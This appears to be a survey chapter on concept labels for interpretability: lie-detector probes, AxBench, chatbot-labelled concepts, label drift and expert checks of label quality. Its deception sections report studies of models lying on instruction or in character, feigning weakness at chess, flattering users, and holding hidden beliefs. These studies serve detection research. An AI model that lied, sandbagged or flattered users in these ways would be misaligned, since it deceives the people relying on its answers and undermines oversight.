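True-or-false templates cover statements of fact, but researchers who want to detect lying usually get examples by instructing a model to lie or to play a character who would. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared probes fitted to several such training sets. They had three language models answer about 1,500 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and kept only questions on which the two answers clearly conflicted.

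In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could then succeed by recognising the flat-earther prompt without considering the answer. For the second test, they placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a third test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". The AUCs for ranking correct answers above false ones, with Llama 3.3 70B, were:

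| Text used to train the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false template statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
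| Template statements and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The training set in the third row pairs the same true scientific facts with opposite instructions, so half of the examples are labeled "dishonest" although every sentence is true. The label therefore describes the instruction rather than the text. When both answers follow the same prompt, the probe does slightly worse than guessing.

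The third test suggests that the first four probes respond strongly to whether the model is doing as it was told. Honest answers usually comply with a model's training and instructions, and most probe training sets contain few examples that separate compliance from honesty. von Klinski and colleagues designed the training set in the last row to separate them. They told the model always to give the wrong answer, inserted both the right and the wrong answer, and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. The resulting probe's perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising. Its improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence, because it had seen no characters in training.

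Their other results show that unknown cues remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, but its AUC for the characters was 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found the same pattern with other kinds of lying. Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they had been trained on, but one probe scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false text. Training on all the kinds together gave high scores on each. This shows that those datasets share a direction, but not that the direction would work on a kind of lie missing from all of them.

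### Using the model's own answers

One possible reason for these failures is that the model under study did not write many of the training texts. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting lies that models produced themselves in 12 settings, such as agreeing with a user's mistake or pretending to be bad at chess. They then fine-tuned models to recognise these lies. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which gives it more freedom than a linear probe has. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning, so training on lies the models wrote themselves did not solve the problem.

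Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, also used models' own answers, this time to trivia questions. Wrong answers may be longer or more hesitant than right ones, so the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and labelled each pair by whether the added word correctly described the answer. Each answer appears equally often with either label, so its length alone can't predict the label.

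On the model Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe for correct answers had an AUC of 0.77 on the trivia questions it was trained for, but 0.65 and 0.54 on two other question sets. The balanced design had an AUC of 0.76 on the trivia questions, and 0.74 and 0.65 on the other two sets. Across three models, the balanced design did better in five of six such transfers. The two designs also took activations from different words, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

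The balance also does not remove length as completely as Bhandari and colleagues suggest. Suppose that 70% of right answers are short and 70% of wrong ones are long. A probe that associates short answers with "True" and long ones with "False" will be right 70% of the time without any information about correctness. This combination would be hard for a linear probe to learn, but theirs was non-linear. Its performance on new questions is the evidence that it learned something better.

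### When it is unclear whether an answer is a lie

The labels for false statements discussed so far can be checked against facts. Whether a statement is deceptive also depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples they need, and describe three obstacles to getting them.

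A model may give a misleading answer by reflex, without aiming to mislead. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may have learned only a response to the name. Smith and colleagues compare this with an opossum playing dead. To tell a reflex from a plan, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with what the listener would believe.

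The model may also be playing a character rather than lying. In one widely used test, the prompt gives the model the role of a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied by describing its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. The test's rules would label this reply dishonest. But an author who writes a lying character is not lying to the reader, and it is unclear whether the model is closer to the author or to the character.

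Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it hard to make Gemini give up that identity. But telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked for the secret agent and similar roles. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Labels based on a model's behaviour can miss the reasons for that behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe a test that warns the model that a correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon, then asks for a single letter. The test counts a wrong letter as deception. But Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which makes it doubtful that the answer was meant to deceive.

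Von Klinski and colleagues make the label more definite by counting an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as a helpful assistant. They checked consistency by asking each question five times. By this definition, the flat-earther's answer is a lie even if it is faithful to the character. Such labels are useful for protecting users from falsehoods, but a probe trained on them shouldn't be described as detecting an intention to deceive.

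Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. The labels were least reliable where a model seemed to flatter the user. The researchers had originally labelled every change of answer toward the user's stated opinion as a lie, but answers also change by chance. The reviewed labels often matched the researchers' own judgement better, though the researchers still found them difficult to trust.

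Another solution is to read the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes its plan. Smith and colleagues point out that this labels all unspoken deception as honest. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities had worked on instructed lies but did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that can be read there.

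A true-or-false label also cannot mark statements that the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises the assumptions behind existing truth probes and uses more than two classes instead.

### Counting words in AxBench

Generated labels for ordinary subjects don't raise the puzzles about belief. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare methods for detecting and controlling 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses that included it. Gemma wrote the 72 responses without it, with no special instruction, and these were the same for every concept.

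In training, knowing which model wrote a text is therefore enough to predict its label perfectly. A probe could learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style and would seem to have found the concept. The test set partly guards against this with *hard negatives*, texts in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. If half the negatives in a test were hard negatives, a probe that detected only which model wrote each text would score 0.75, because it would rank the Gemma texts correctly and guess about the hard negatives.

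For comparison, Wu, Arora and colleagues tested a classifier that only counts words and has no access to Gemma's activations. Its average AUC was 0.914, against 0.942 for the best method, the difference between mean activations. Counting words therefore achieved about 94% of the best method's improvement over guessing. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a text about the Golden Gate Bridge normally contains those words, and they note that their list leans towards concepts tied to particular words. But an AUC of 0.94 is weak evidence that a direction represents anything more abstract than vocabulary.

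How well a method detected concepts was also a poor predictor of how well it controlled the model's output. A linear probe detected concepts with an AUC of 0.940, almost the same as the difference of means. But when the researchers added each method's direction to Gemma's activations to make it write about the concept, the probe's direction scored 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the difference of means scored 0.239. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A language model also gave these scores, judging whether each text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

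The comparison also included sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features without concept labels. When Wu, Arora and colleagues used the generated labels to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the control score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at control.

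### Chatbot labels in text concept bottleneck models

A CBM for text needs a label for every concept in every training passage, so using a chatbot to label them is attractive. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a CBM that relies on ChatGPT for this. The prompt contains three passages labelled by people, one each for "positive", "negative" and "unknown", followed by a new passage for ChatGPT to label. ChatGPT also proposes extra concepts, such as "soundtrack" for film reviews.

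Where human labels for a concept already exist, researchers can compare ChatGPT's labels with them. For a concept that ChatGPT proposed, they have to collect human labels first. They also need to check what "positive" means. If it means that the reviewer liked the soundtrack, the label already reflects part of the reviewer's opinion of the film. If a chatbot infers the label from the review's general enthusiasm, the label will help the CBM predict the rating even if the reviewer never mentioned the music.

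*What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a more careful check, for texts generated with and without concepts such as ambition and envy. A language model relabelled all the texts, and four people labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.75 for both concepts. At that level, if half the texts contained the concept, two annotators would disagree on about one text in eight. This kappa measures how well the annotators agreed with one another, not how often the model's labels matched theirs.

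The annotators could also mark a text as borderline, and the final datasets kept only texts whose majority label would stay the same if the unsure annotator changed their label. This removes doubtful labels, but also the cases where a definition of envy matters most. A detector can score well on the remaining texts and still be of little use for a passage that mixes envy with admiration.

Using the final decision, such as a review's star rating, to correct chatbot labels leads directly to leakage, because it builds that decision into the concept labels. For example, a program could delete the label "bad food" from every five-star restaurant review. This would remove some mistakes, but it would also erase the complaint of a diner who disliked the food and loved everything else.

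### Where writing the examples pays off

Generated text is most useful for concepts that are rare in ordinary writing. If envy appears in one passage in 10,000, finding 72 examples means reading about 720,000 passages. Wu, Arora and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, so 72 would cost less than half a cent. The saving is worthwhile as long as someone reads a sample to check that the texts contain the concept, and the texts resemble the passages that the explanation is meant to cover.

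The other large advantage of generated text is that researchers can control its content. They can write a collection in which true statements are negated half the time, or one in which obeying an instruction is unrelated to telling the truth. Neither kind of collection occurs naturally. Both kinds of balance improved their probes, but the researchers first had to suspect the particular cue. Von Klinski and colleagues' comparison shows this limit. One of its probes was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so its AUC hardly changed when the test prompts did. But the pairs did not separate honesty from compliance, and the probe had the lowest score of all on the formatting test.

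The researcher can fix the pair of requests for a report in the same way. "Could you kindly send me the report?" and "Could you finally send me the report?" differ by only one word, so a probe can no longer use length to tell them apart. It could still learn the words "kindly" and "finally", so the researcher needs many pairs that differ in other ways. She also needs a few people to confirm that "finally" sounds as impatient to them as it does to her.

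## How concept labels change over time

Each comparison with people so far took place at a single point in time. But a company may use a concept such as "suspicious payment" for years, and labels that matched the experts' judgement at the start may stop matching it.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a website marks comments as toxic if they contain a word from a list. Users may start to insult each other more or less often, which changes how common the concept is. They may switch to misspellings and emoji that are not on the list, which changes the inputs. Staff may revise the label source by adding or deleting words. People may also change what they mean by "toxic", perhaps because a word they used to find harmless now offends them.

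The share of comments that the list marks depends on three numbers:

$$P(w=1) = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of comments that really are toxic, $d$ is the share of toxic comments that the list marks (the detection rate), and $f$ is the share of harmless comments that it marks (the false-alarm rate). If toxic comments become more common, $\pi$ rises. New inputs or a revised list change $d$ and $f$. A change in the meaning of "toxic" can alter all three numbers without altering any labels, because it changes which comments count as toxic.

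*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines three kinds of shift for a model that predicts a target from an input. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the target does not. In label shift, also called label drift, the target's values become more or less frequent. In concept drift, the relationship between input and target changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) notes that most definitions of concept drift are broader, covering any change in the joint distribution of inputs and target.

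In this literature, "concept" means the target, such as fraud, and not a property that an explanation refers to. Fraud can drift in the statistical sense while a company keeps applying the label "suspicious payment" exactly as before. A change in how often a concept label is applied is only one form of label drift, since a source can mark the same share of examples but choose different ones.

### A decline that exists only in the labels

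Barboza and colleagues point out that changes with different causes can look the same in the data. The rule from the 88% example shows how misleading this can be. The concept occurred in 20% of cases, and the rule marked 80% of those and 10% of the others. Suppose the cases are payments, and that a year later the concept is just as common but the rule's trigger accompanies it only half the time:

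| Per 1,000 payments | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Have the concept | 200 | 200 |
| Have the concept and are marked | 160 | 100 |
| Lack the concept but are marked | 80 | 80 |
| Marked in total | 240 | 180 |

The labelled frequency falls from 24% to 18%, so the concept seems to have become a quarter less common. An analyst who tries to correct this using the rule's first-year error rates will make the mistake worse. Solving the formula for $\pi$ gives (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 11%, so she will conclude that the concept's frequency has fallen by almost half.

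If the concept's true frequency had fallen to 11% and the rule had kept its old error rates, the frequency of the labels would also have fallen to 18%. Researchers could tell the two cases apart with gold labels from both years, but not from label frequency alone. The rule's error rates can also change while label frequency stays the same. If the false-alarm rate had risen from 10% to 17.5% in the same year, the rule would still have marked 240 payments, but only 100 of them correctly, compared with 160 before.

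When the labels change, explanations change too, even if the model treats payments the same way. Suppose a fraud model flags 60% of payments with the concept and 10% of payments without it in both years, a true difference of 50 percentage points. Someone who compares marked with unmarked payments will find a difference of 31 points in the first year and 22 in the second, and may wrongly report that the model now relies less on the concept.

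With TCAV, the result can even reverse. For example, a pattern-based CAV (a difference of mean activations) fitted to the rule's labels has a weight of 1 on the trigger in both years, but its weight on the concept falls from 0.61 to 0.43 because the trigger and the concept occur together less often. If a model's score rises by 2 with the concept and falls by 1 with the trigger, a step along the first year's CAV raises the score by 0.23, and a step along the second year's lowers it by 0.13. The TCAV score therefore drops from 1 to 0, even though the model is the same.

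A CBM behaves differently because it has already learned from the old labels. Its explanations for old payments stay the same until someone retrains it. But a test against the new labels may show a change in concept accuracy even though the model hasn't changed, and a developer who responds by retraining will then change the model.

### Revised rules and the labels they affect

In that example, the payments changed and the rule did not. Companies also rewrite their rules, and if they keep both versions they can work out exactly which old labels are out of date. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this situation rule-induced concept shift and defines the affected records as

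$$A = \{\, r \in R : Q_{\mathrm{old}}(r) \neq Q_{\mathrm{new}}(r) \,\}$$

where $A$ is the set of affected records, $R$ is the set of all stored records, $r$ is one record, and $Q_{\mathrm{old}}(r)$ and $Q_{\mathrm{new}}(r)$ are the labels that the old and new rules give it. If a rule marks payments above 5,000 and the company lowers the threshold to 3,000, only payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000 get a different label. The size of the edit says little about the size of this set. Changing one number could affect a handful of payments or most of them.

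The simplest way to find the affected records is to run the new rule on every record. That can be slow if the rule has to search a customer's history or follow links between accounts. Lamaakal's method instead stores each label's *provenance*, the conditions that decided it. When the rule changes, a program lists the differences between the old and new versions and skips every record whose label those differences cannot have changed.

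Suppose the rule marks a payment if it is foreign or above the threshold. A foreign payment of 4,000 stays marked when the threshold moves, because an "or" needs only one true condition. The program has to recheck a domestic payment of 4,000, because its label depends on the threshold. If a rule joins its conditions with "and", a record stays unmarked as long as one condition stays false, so the program can skip it too. Lamaakal proves that skipping these records never misses a changed label, provided that the rule always gives the same answer for the same record. If applying the new rule requires human judgement, people label a selection of the unclear cases. The predictor then learns from the changed records and a sample of unchanged ones, so that it retains what is still valid.

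To test the method, Lamaakal built RuleShift-Bench from four datasets: 6.4 million simulated mobile payments, census records, network traffic and a citation graph of scientific papers. The main results are averages over five kinds of revision, such as moving a threshold, adding a condition or turning an "and" into an "or":

| Strategy | Accuracy | History reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old predictor | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
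| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |
| Trace affected labels, then retrain fully | 92.1% | 14.7% | 515 s |
| Trace affected labels, then update | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |

Tracing came within half a point of the result from starting again and took less than a fifth of the time. The advantage shrinks when a revision affects most records or when nobody has kept the provenance. Without provenance, the method had to go through the whole history and took 862 seconds.

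Lamaakal reports that the method recovered 94.6% of the affected records. The method is proven to recover all of them under certain conditions, so some of those conditions may not have held in the benchmark. The reported figure for a random selection of the same size, 14.7% of the history, is 71.1%. Such a selection should contain only about 14.7% of the affected records, so the measure may count something else.

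The benchmark concerns prediction targets, such as whether a payment counts as risky, and Lamaakal constructed all the revisions. But the definition of affected records also applies directly to concept labels made by rules. In JOEL, the fraud model described earlier, a payment gets a concept label if it triggers any rule linked to that concept. Suppose the specialists decided that trying several cards no longer implies "suspicious payment" and deleted that link. Only payments that had triggered this rule, and no other rule linked to the concept, would lose the label. Balayan and colleagues' test on payments from two months later could not have shown whether such a revision was an improvement, because it used rule labels throughout.

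The benchmark's accuracy figures have the same limitation, since they measure agreement with the revised rule. If the new threshold is further than the old one was from what analysts consider suspicious, perfect relabelling will make the explanation worse. The tracing also requires a rule that a program can read and compare with the previous version, and many label sources have no such rule.

### Revisions with a known date

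Medical diagnosis codes are a common source of borrowed labels, and their revisions are public. On 1 October 2015, the United States switched to a new version of the International Classification of Diseases, as *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* describes. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims from 2010 to 2017 for more than 18 million people. In some diagnostic categories, the number of people with a diagnosis jumped or dropped by 20% or more at the switch.

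Illnesses seldom become a fifth more common overnight, so a sudden step on that date probably comes from the change in codes. Yearly totals are less informative. *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016* found that rates among US veterans were similar before and after the switch for most conditions but changed greatly for a few, including falls in mental health and substance use disorders. It could not determine the reasons. A revision can therefore leave most labels almost unchanged while altering a few a great deal, which an average over all labels would hide.

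Suppose a hospital uses a fixed model to predict readmission from doctors' notes, and explains its predictions with concepts labelled by diagnosis code. If new codes leave out a fifth of the patients who used to count as having a substance use disorder, the concept will appear in fewer explanations even though the model hasn't changed. If the missing patients are mostly mild cases, a CAV fitted to the new labels will also point more towards severe illness. If the model also takes the codes as inputs, its predictions may change too, and the new labels will then account for only part of the change in explanations.

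Long records can contain several such breaks. *Transitions between versions of the International Classification of Diseases* uses data from the Canadian province of Manitoba that cover 1974 to 2018 and span three versions of the classification.

The chess engine Stockfish no longer produces the scores that McGrath and colleagues used as labels for "king safety" and "threats". In version 16.1, the Stockfish team deleted the hand-written evaluation that computed those scores, leaving only neural networks to evaluate positions. Stockfish 18 added "Threat Inputs", but these are input features for the network, and the program does not add them up into a threats score that a researcher could use as a label.

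A researcher who repeated the AlphaZero study with the current version of Stockfish could still get an overall evaluation of each position, but it would differ from the old one. If Stockfish's new network accounts for imminent captures, which the old function did not, a probe for the overall evaluation may fit better, and AlphaZero would seem to have moved closer to the concept. But the label would no longer come from factors that a programmer chose and named, so a good fit would show only that two neural networks agree.

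Researchers usually deal with this by staying with the old version. McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8 so that they could relate their results to an earlier study of AlphaZero's play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) still use Stockfish 8's concepts in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* to study Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural chess program. They found that the network often reaches the winning move of a puzzle in its middle layers and then discards it, as its later layers give more weight to safer concepts and less to aggressive ones. When they steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose winning moves it had discarded. Because both studies use the same label source, "king safety" means the same thing in each, though it may not match what players mean by the term today.

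### Revisions that nobody announces

Researchers can keep an old version only if they control it. Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw repeatedly retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. It announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all.

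Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the service. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 sentence beginnings whose published scores date from before September 2020. Of these, 21,744 had published scores above 0.5, the threshold for toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, 11,676 were above the threshold, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The texts were identical, so neither new inputs nor a change in how people write can explain the difference.

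Using these scores as concept labels would have produced different explanations of the same language model in 2020 and 2023. Almost half of the positive examples used to fit a CAV for "toxic" in 2020 would have been labelled non-toxic by 2023. If these were mainly borderline prompts, a CAV fitted to the 2023 labels would represent stronger language than the 2020 one. The concept's base rate also fell from 22% to 12%, and a rarer concept is more likely to drop out of a weighted-sum explanation of the kind Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted.

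The revisions also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to measure how often 37 language models produced toxic text. Only about six months after HELM launched, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same saved outputs. The toxic share changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

These figures do not show that the labels got worse, because Pozzobon and colleagues compared two versions of the service only with each other, not with human judgments. Jigsaw retrained the service partly to remove biases, and Hartmann and colleagues note that an early version rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Correcting such errors would reduce the number of toxic labels and make the labels more accurate, so a researcher cannot tell from a change in scores alone whether the service has corrected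 errors or introduced new ones.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the Perspective service will close on 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users who need a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but after the closure nobody will be able to get Perspective labels for new texts. A concept detector trained on Perspective labels therefore cannot be checked on new texts by the same standard. Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's moderation service could create the same dependence, because it uses a model name that always refers to the latest version, so the model may change while the name stays the same.

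Researchers who label text with a commercial language model face this problem too. *OLAF* (2025) notes that providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its identifier, and that researchers rarely examine whether labels are stable across versions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests recording the model version and the prompt. This helps later readers understand the labels, but they still cannot run a model that the provider has withdrawn.

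Suppose a researcher uses a chatbot's labels for "good soundtrack" to explain a fixed model that predicts film ratings, then switches to a newer chatbot. The old chatbot inferred the label from a review's general enthusiasm, while the new one requires the review to mention the music. If the old one marks 400 of 1,000 positively rated reviews and the new one marks 150, the soundtrack will seem much less important to the rating model after the switch. The later explanation is probably better, but the difference between the two comes from the change of chatbot, since the rating model stayed the same.

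Relabelling a fixed set of texts can reveal such changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives an example log in which agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, starts at 0.61 in August 2025. It falls to 0.58 after a model update in October and to 0.53 in November, after a change in numerical precision. But a single kappa does not show which labels changed. Researchers also cannot trace the changes as Lamaakal does, because a newly released model comes with no list of edited conditions.

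Predicting which labels will change may not work either. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that a new release would fail a particular programming task that the previous release had solved. Signals based on changes in the models' probabilities did fairly well for one Qwen update but little better than guessing for others. If the same is true of labelling, it is safest to treat every label as possibly affected after an update.

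### When people change what they mean

A frozen label source can also drift, because its labels stay the same while people's use of the concept's name changes. For example, readers might consider 200 of 1,000 comments toxic, and a word list might mark 160 of these and 80 harmless ones. Readers later learn that a phrase in 50 unmarked comments they had considered harmless is a coded insult. They now consider 250 comments toxic, so the list's detection rate has fallen from 80% to 64%. Rerunning the list would not reveal this, because it would mark the same 240 comments.

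Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining because slurs and coded language evolve, but they object to the missing version numbers and records of changes. Keeping a source fixed makes explanations from different years comparable, but its labels may gradually stop matching what readers understand by the word. Updating the source can keep it closer to current usage but makes those explanations harder to compare. A researcher who has both versions can label the same examples with each and report both results.

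Only new judgements from people can reveal a change in meaning, and these judgements are uncertain. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), experts and three language models judged whether and how the meanings of keywords in scientific texts had changed. In astrophysics, pairs of models gave the same answer for an average of 59% of 497 keywords, with a kappa of 0.40. The experts agreed with one another no better than with the models.

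Comparing labels from different years requires a baseline, as does comparing CAVs from different datasets. If two groups of annotators label the same comments five years apart and disagree on 15% of them, the meaning of "toxic" has not necessarily changed, because two groups working in the same month might have disagreed on 12%.

### Following one explanation through time

Very little published work follows a concept explanation over time. The nearest example is the AlphaZero study, which followed concepts through a million steps of training. McGrath and colleagues used the same positions from human games and the same Stockfish 8 functions at every stage, so any real change had to come from the network. If they had updated Stockfish halfway through, they could not have told whether the network or the label had changed. Early in training, Stockfish's overall evaluation was almost impossible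 to predict from the activations. Predictions began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. The score for material imbalance, which compares the two sides' pieces, became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

In *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, Stępka and Stefanowski (2025) compare a different kind of explanation, the group counterfactual, before and after the data shift. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to an input that would reverse the model's decision, and a group counterfactual gives one change that works for many similar inputs. In one case, a cluster of examples disappears from the data, so one of the groups that the explanations described no longer exists, but the old and new models still give almost the same predictions.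 The data are artificial, and the explanations refer to numerical inputs, not to concepts that people have labelled. Stępka and Stefanowski describe a comprehensive explanation of drift as an open challenge.

Studies of drift in real data usually measure predictions. Holzinger and Colletti train models on all the data up to a certain period and test them on every period, earlier and later, which gives a grid of scores. In one of their datasets, the task is to predict the sex of American high-school seniors from 37,921 portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. One could build a similar grid for a concept by keeping one model fixed, fitting a CAV to the labels from each decade and testing it on the labels from every other decade.

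A good score in such a grid would not show that a label had kept its meaning. Clothes in the portraits changed greatly over the century, so a CAV for "formal clothes" fitted to the oldest pictures might fail on the newest because the clothes look different. But the labels would probably come from people today, who may call a jacket and tie formal in every picture, even though a pupil in 1905 might have called the same clothes ordinary.

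## Measuring label quality and stating what a concept label means

To check whether a label fits its concept, a researcher has to compare it with people's judgements. How much she can measure depends on how many experts she has and how she chooses the examples they review.

### Choosing examples for experts to check

Suppose a retailer's rules mark 10,000 of 100,000 payments as having "suspicious items". An expert reviews a random sample of 200 marked payments and agrees with 160 of the marks. The estimated precision is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 85%. Halving the width of that interval would require reviewing about four times as many payments.

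Precision does not depend on the suspicious baskets that the rules missed, so the expert also has to review unmarked payments. Suppose she finds the concept in 10 of 200, or 5%. The share of real cases that the rules find is then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_1\,p}{N_1\,p + N_0\,q}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of marked and unmarked payments, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of the two samples that have the concept. Here that is 8,000/(8,000 + 4,500), or 64%. Pooling the two samples would give 160/170, or 94%. That figure is far too high, because each reviewed unmarked payment represents 450 payments and each reviewed marked one only 50.

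The 64% estimate depends heavily on just 10 missed cases, so its interval is wide, at about 49%–77%. If the expert reviewed 800 unmarked payments and found the concept in 40, the interval would narrow to 57%–71%.

The selection has to be random. Debole and colleagues requested expert labels for the concepts their model was least certain about, which is an efficient way to train a model. But those labels would give a misleading error rate because they over-represent hard cases. The expert should also judge each payment before seeing the rule's label, since she might otherwise accept it.

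Published checks of label quality can be very small. In *CURE* (2025), GPT-4o labelled the concepts in Yelp and IMDB reviews, and seven people rated the accuracy of ten annotations from each dataset. All the Yelp ratings and 70% of the IMDB ratings were above the scale's midpoint, and *CURE* concludes that the annotations are reliable enough to use. But even ten correct annotations out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 72%, however many people rated them. The ratings also covered only the concepts that GPT-4o named, so they could not reveal the ones it missed.

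An average can hide a systematic error. Suppose the expert agreed with 135 of the 150 marks on daytime payments (90%), but with only 25 of the 50 on night-time payments (50%). The intervals, 84% to 94% and 37% to 63%, do not overlap. The rule may handle night-time payments badly, or the concept may be rarer at night, which also lowers precision. A rule with the same error rates in both groups, finding 80% of real cases and wrongly marking 10% of the others, has a precision of 89% if half the payments have the concept and 47% if a tenth do.

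The unmarked payments help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose 12,500 of the 100,000 payments were made at night, and 5% of the unmarked payments have the concept, day or night. Among payments without the concept, the rules then wrongly mark about 1% of those made in the daytime and 12% of those made at night. This error is systematic, so a concept detector could learn it.

The same gold labels can also test the detector itself, provided that nobody used them to train it.

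### When experts disagree

With two or more experts, a researcher can measure how consistently people apply a concept. Raw agreement is misleading if the concept is rare. Suppose two experts each mark 50 of 1,000 payments, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 92% of the payments, mainly because both leave most of them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

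Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each expert marked payments at random but at her own rate. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16. If each expert had marked half the payments, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

The right response to a low kappa depends on why the experts disagree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on 132 papers and ten interviews with members of annotation teams, distinguishes five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. An error needs correcting, and an ambiguous instruction needs rewriting. If a bird's wing is out of view, no instruction will help, and the label should be "not visible". If analysts have different ideas of what makes a basket suspicious, a majority vote would hide a real difference of opinion.

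Two analysts trained with the same manual may both repeat its mistakes, so even high agreement between them does not show that the labels capture the concept.

A *soft label* records a probability instead of a yes or no, which preserves some of the experts' doubt. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied soft labels for the CUB bird photographs, whose original annotators could express confidence only in words such as "probably". The researchers found that the number they substituted for "probably" could greatly change how well interventions worked.

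They therefore had 89 people distribute probabilities over the possible answers, such as the different tail shapes. Each person did this for 28 groups of concepts on each of two birds, which gave 4,984 soft labels. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, and they often chose 0 or 100. The calibration figures overstate how well people judged their uncertainty, because people correctly gave zero to many rare colours, such as purple. The reference answers were also averages over each species, so a person who correctly described an atypical bird could be counted as wrong.

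When Collins and colleagues used these soft labels as interventions, some corrected the model's answer and others turned a right answer into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels made models more robust, although too much uncertainty was harmful. In the experiments with the original confidence ratings, interventions worked much better with labels averaged over a species than with labels for the individual photograph. The averages also help to identify the species, so this result doesn't show that they describe the photograph better.

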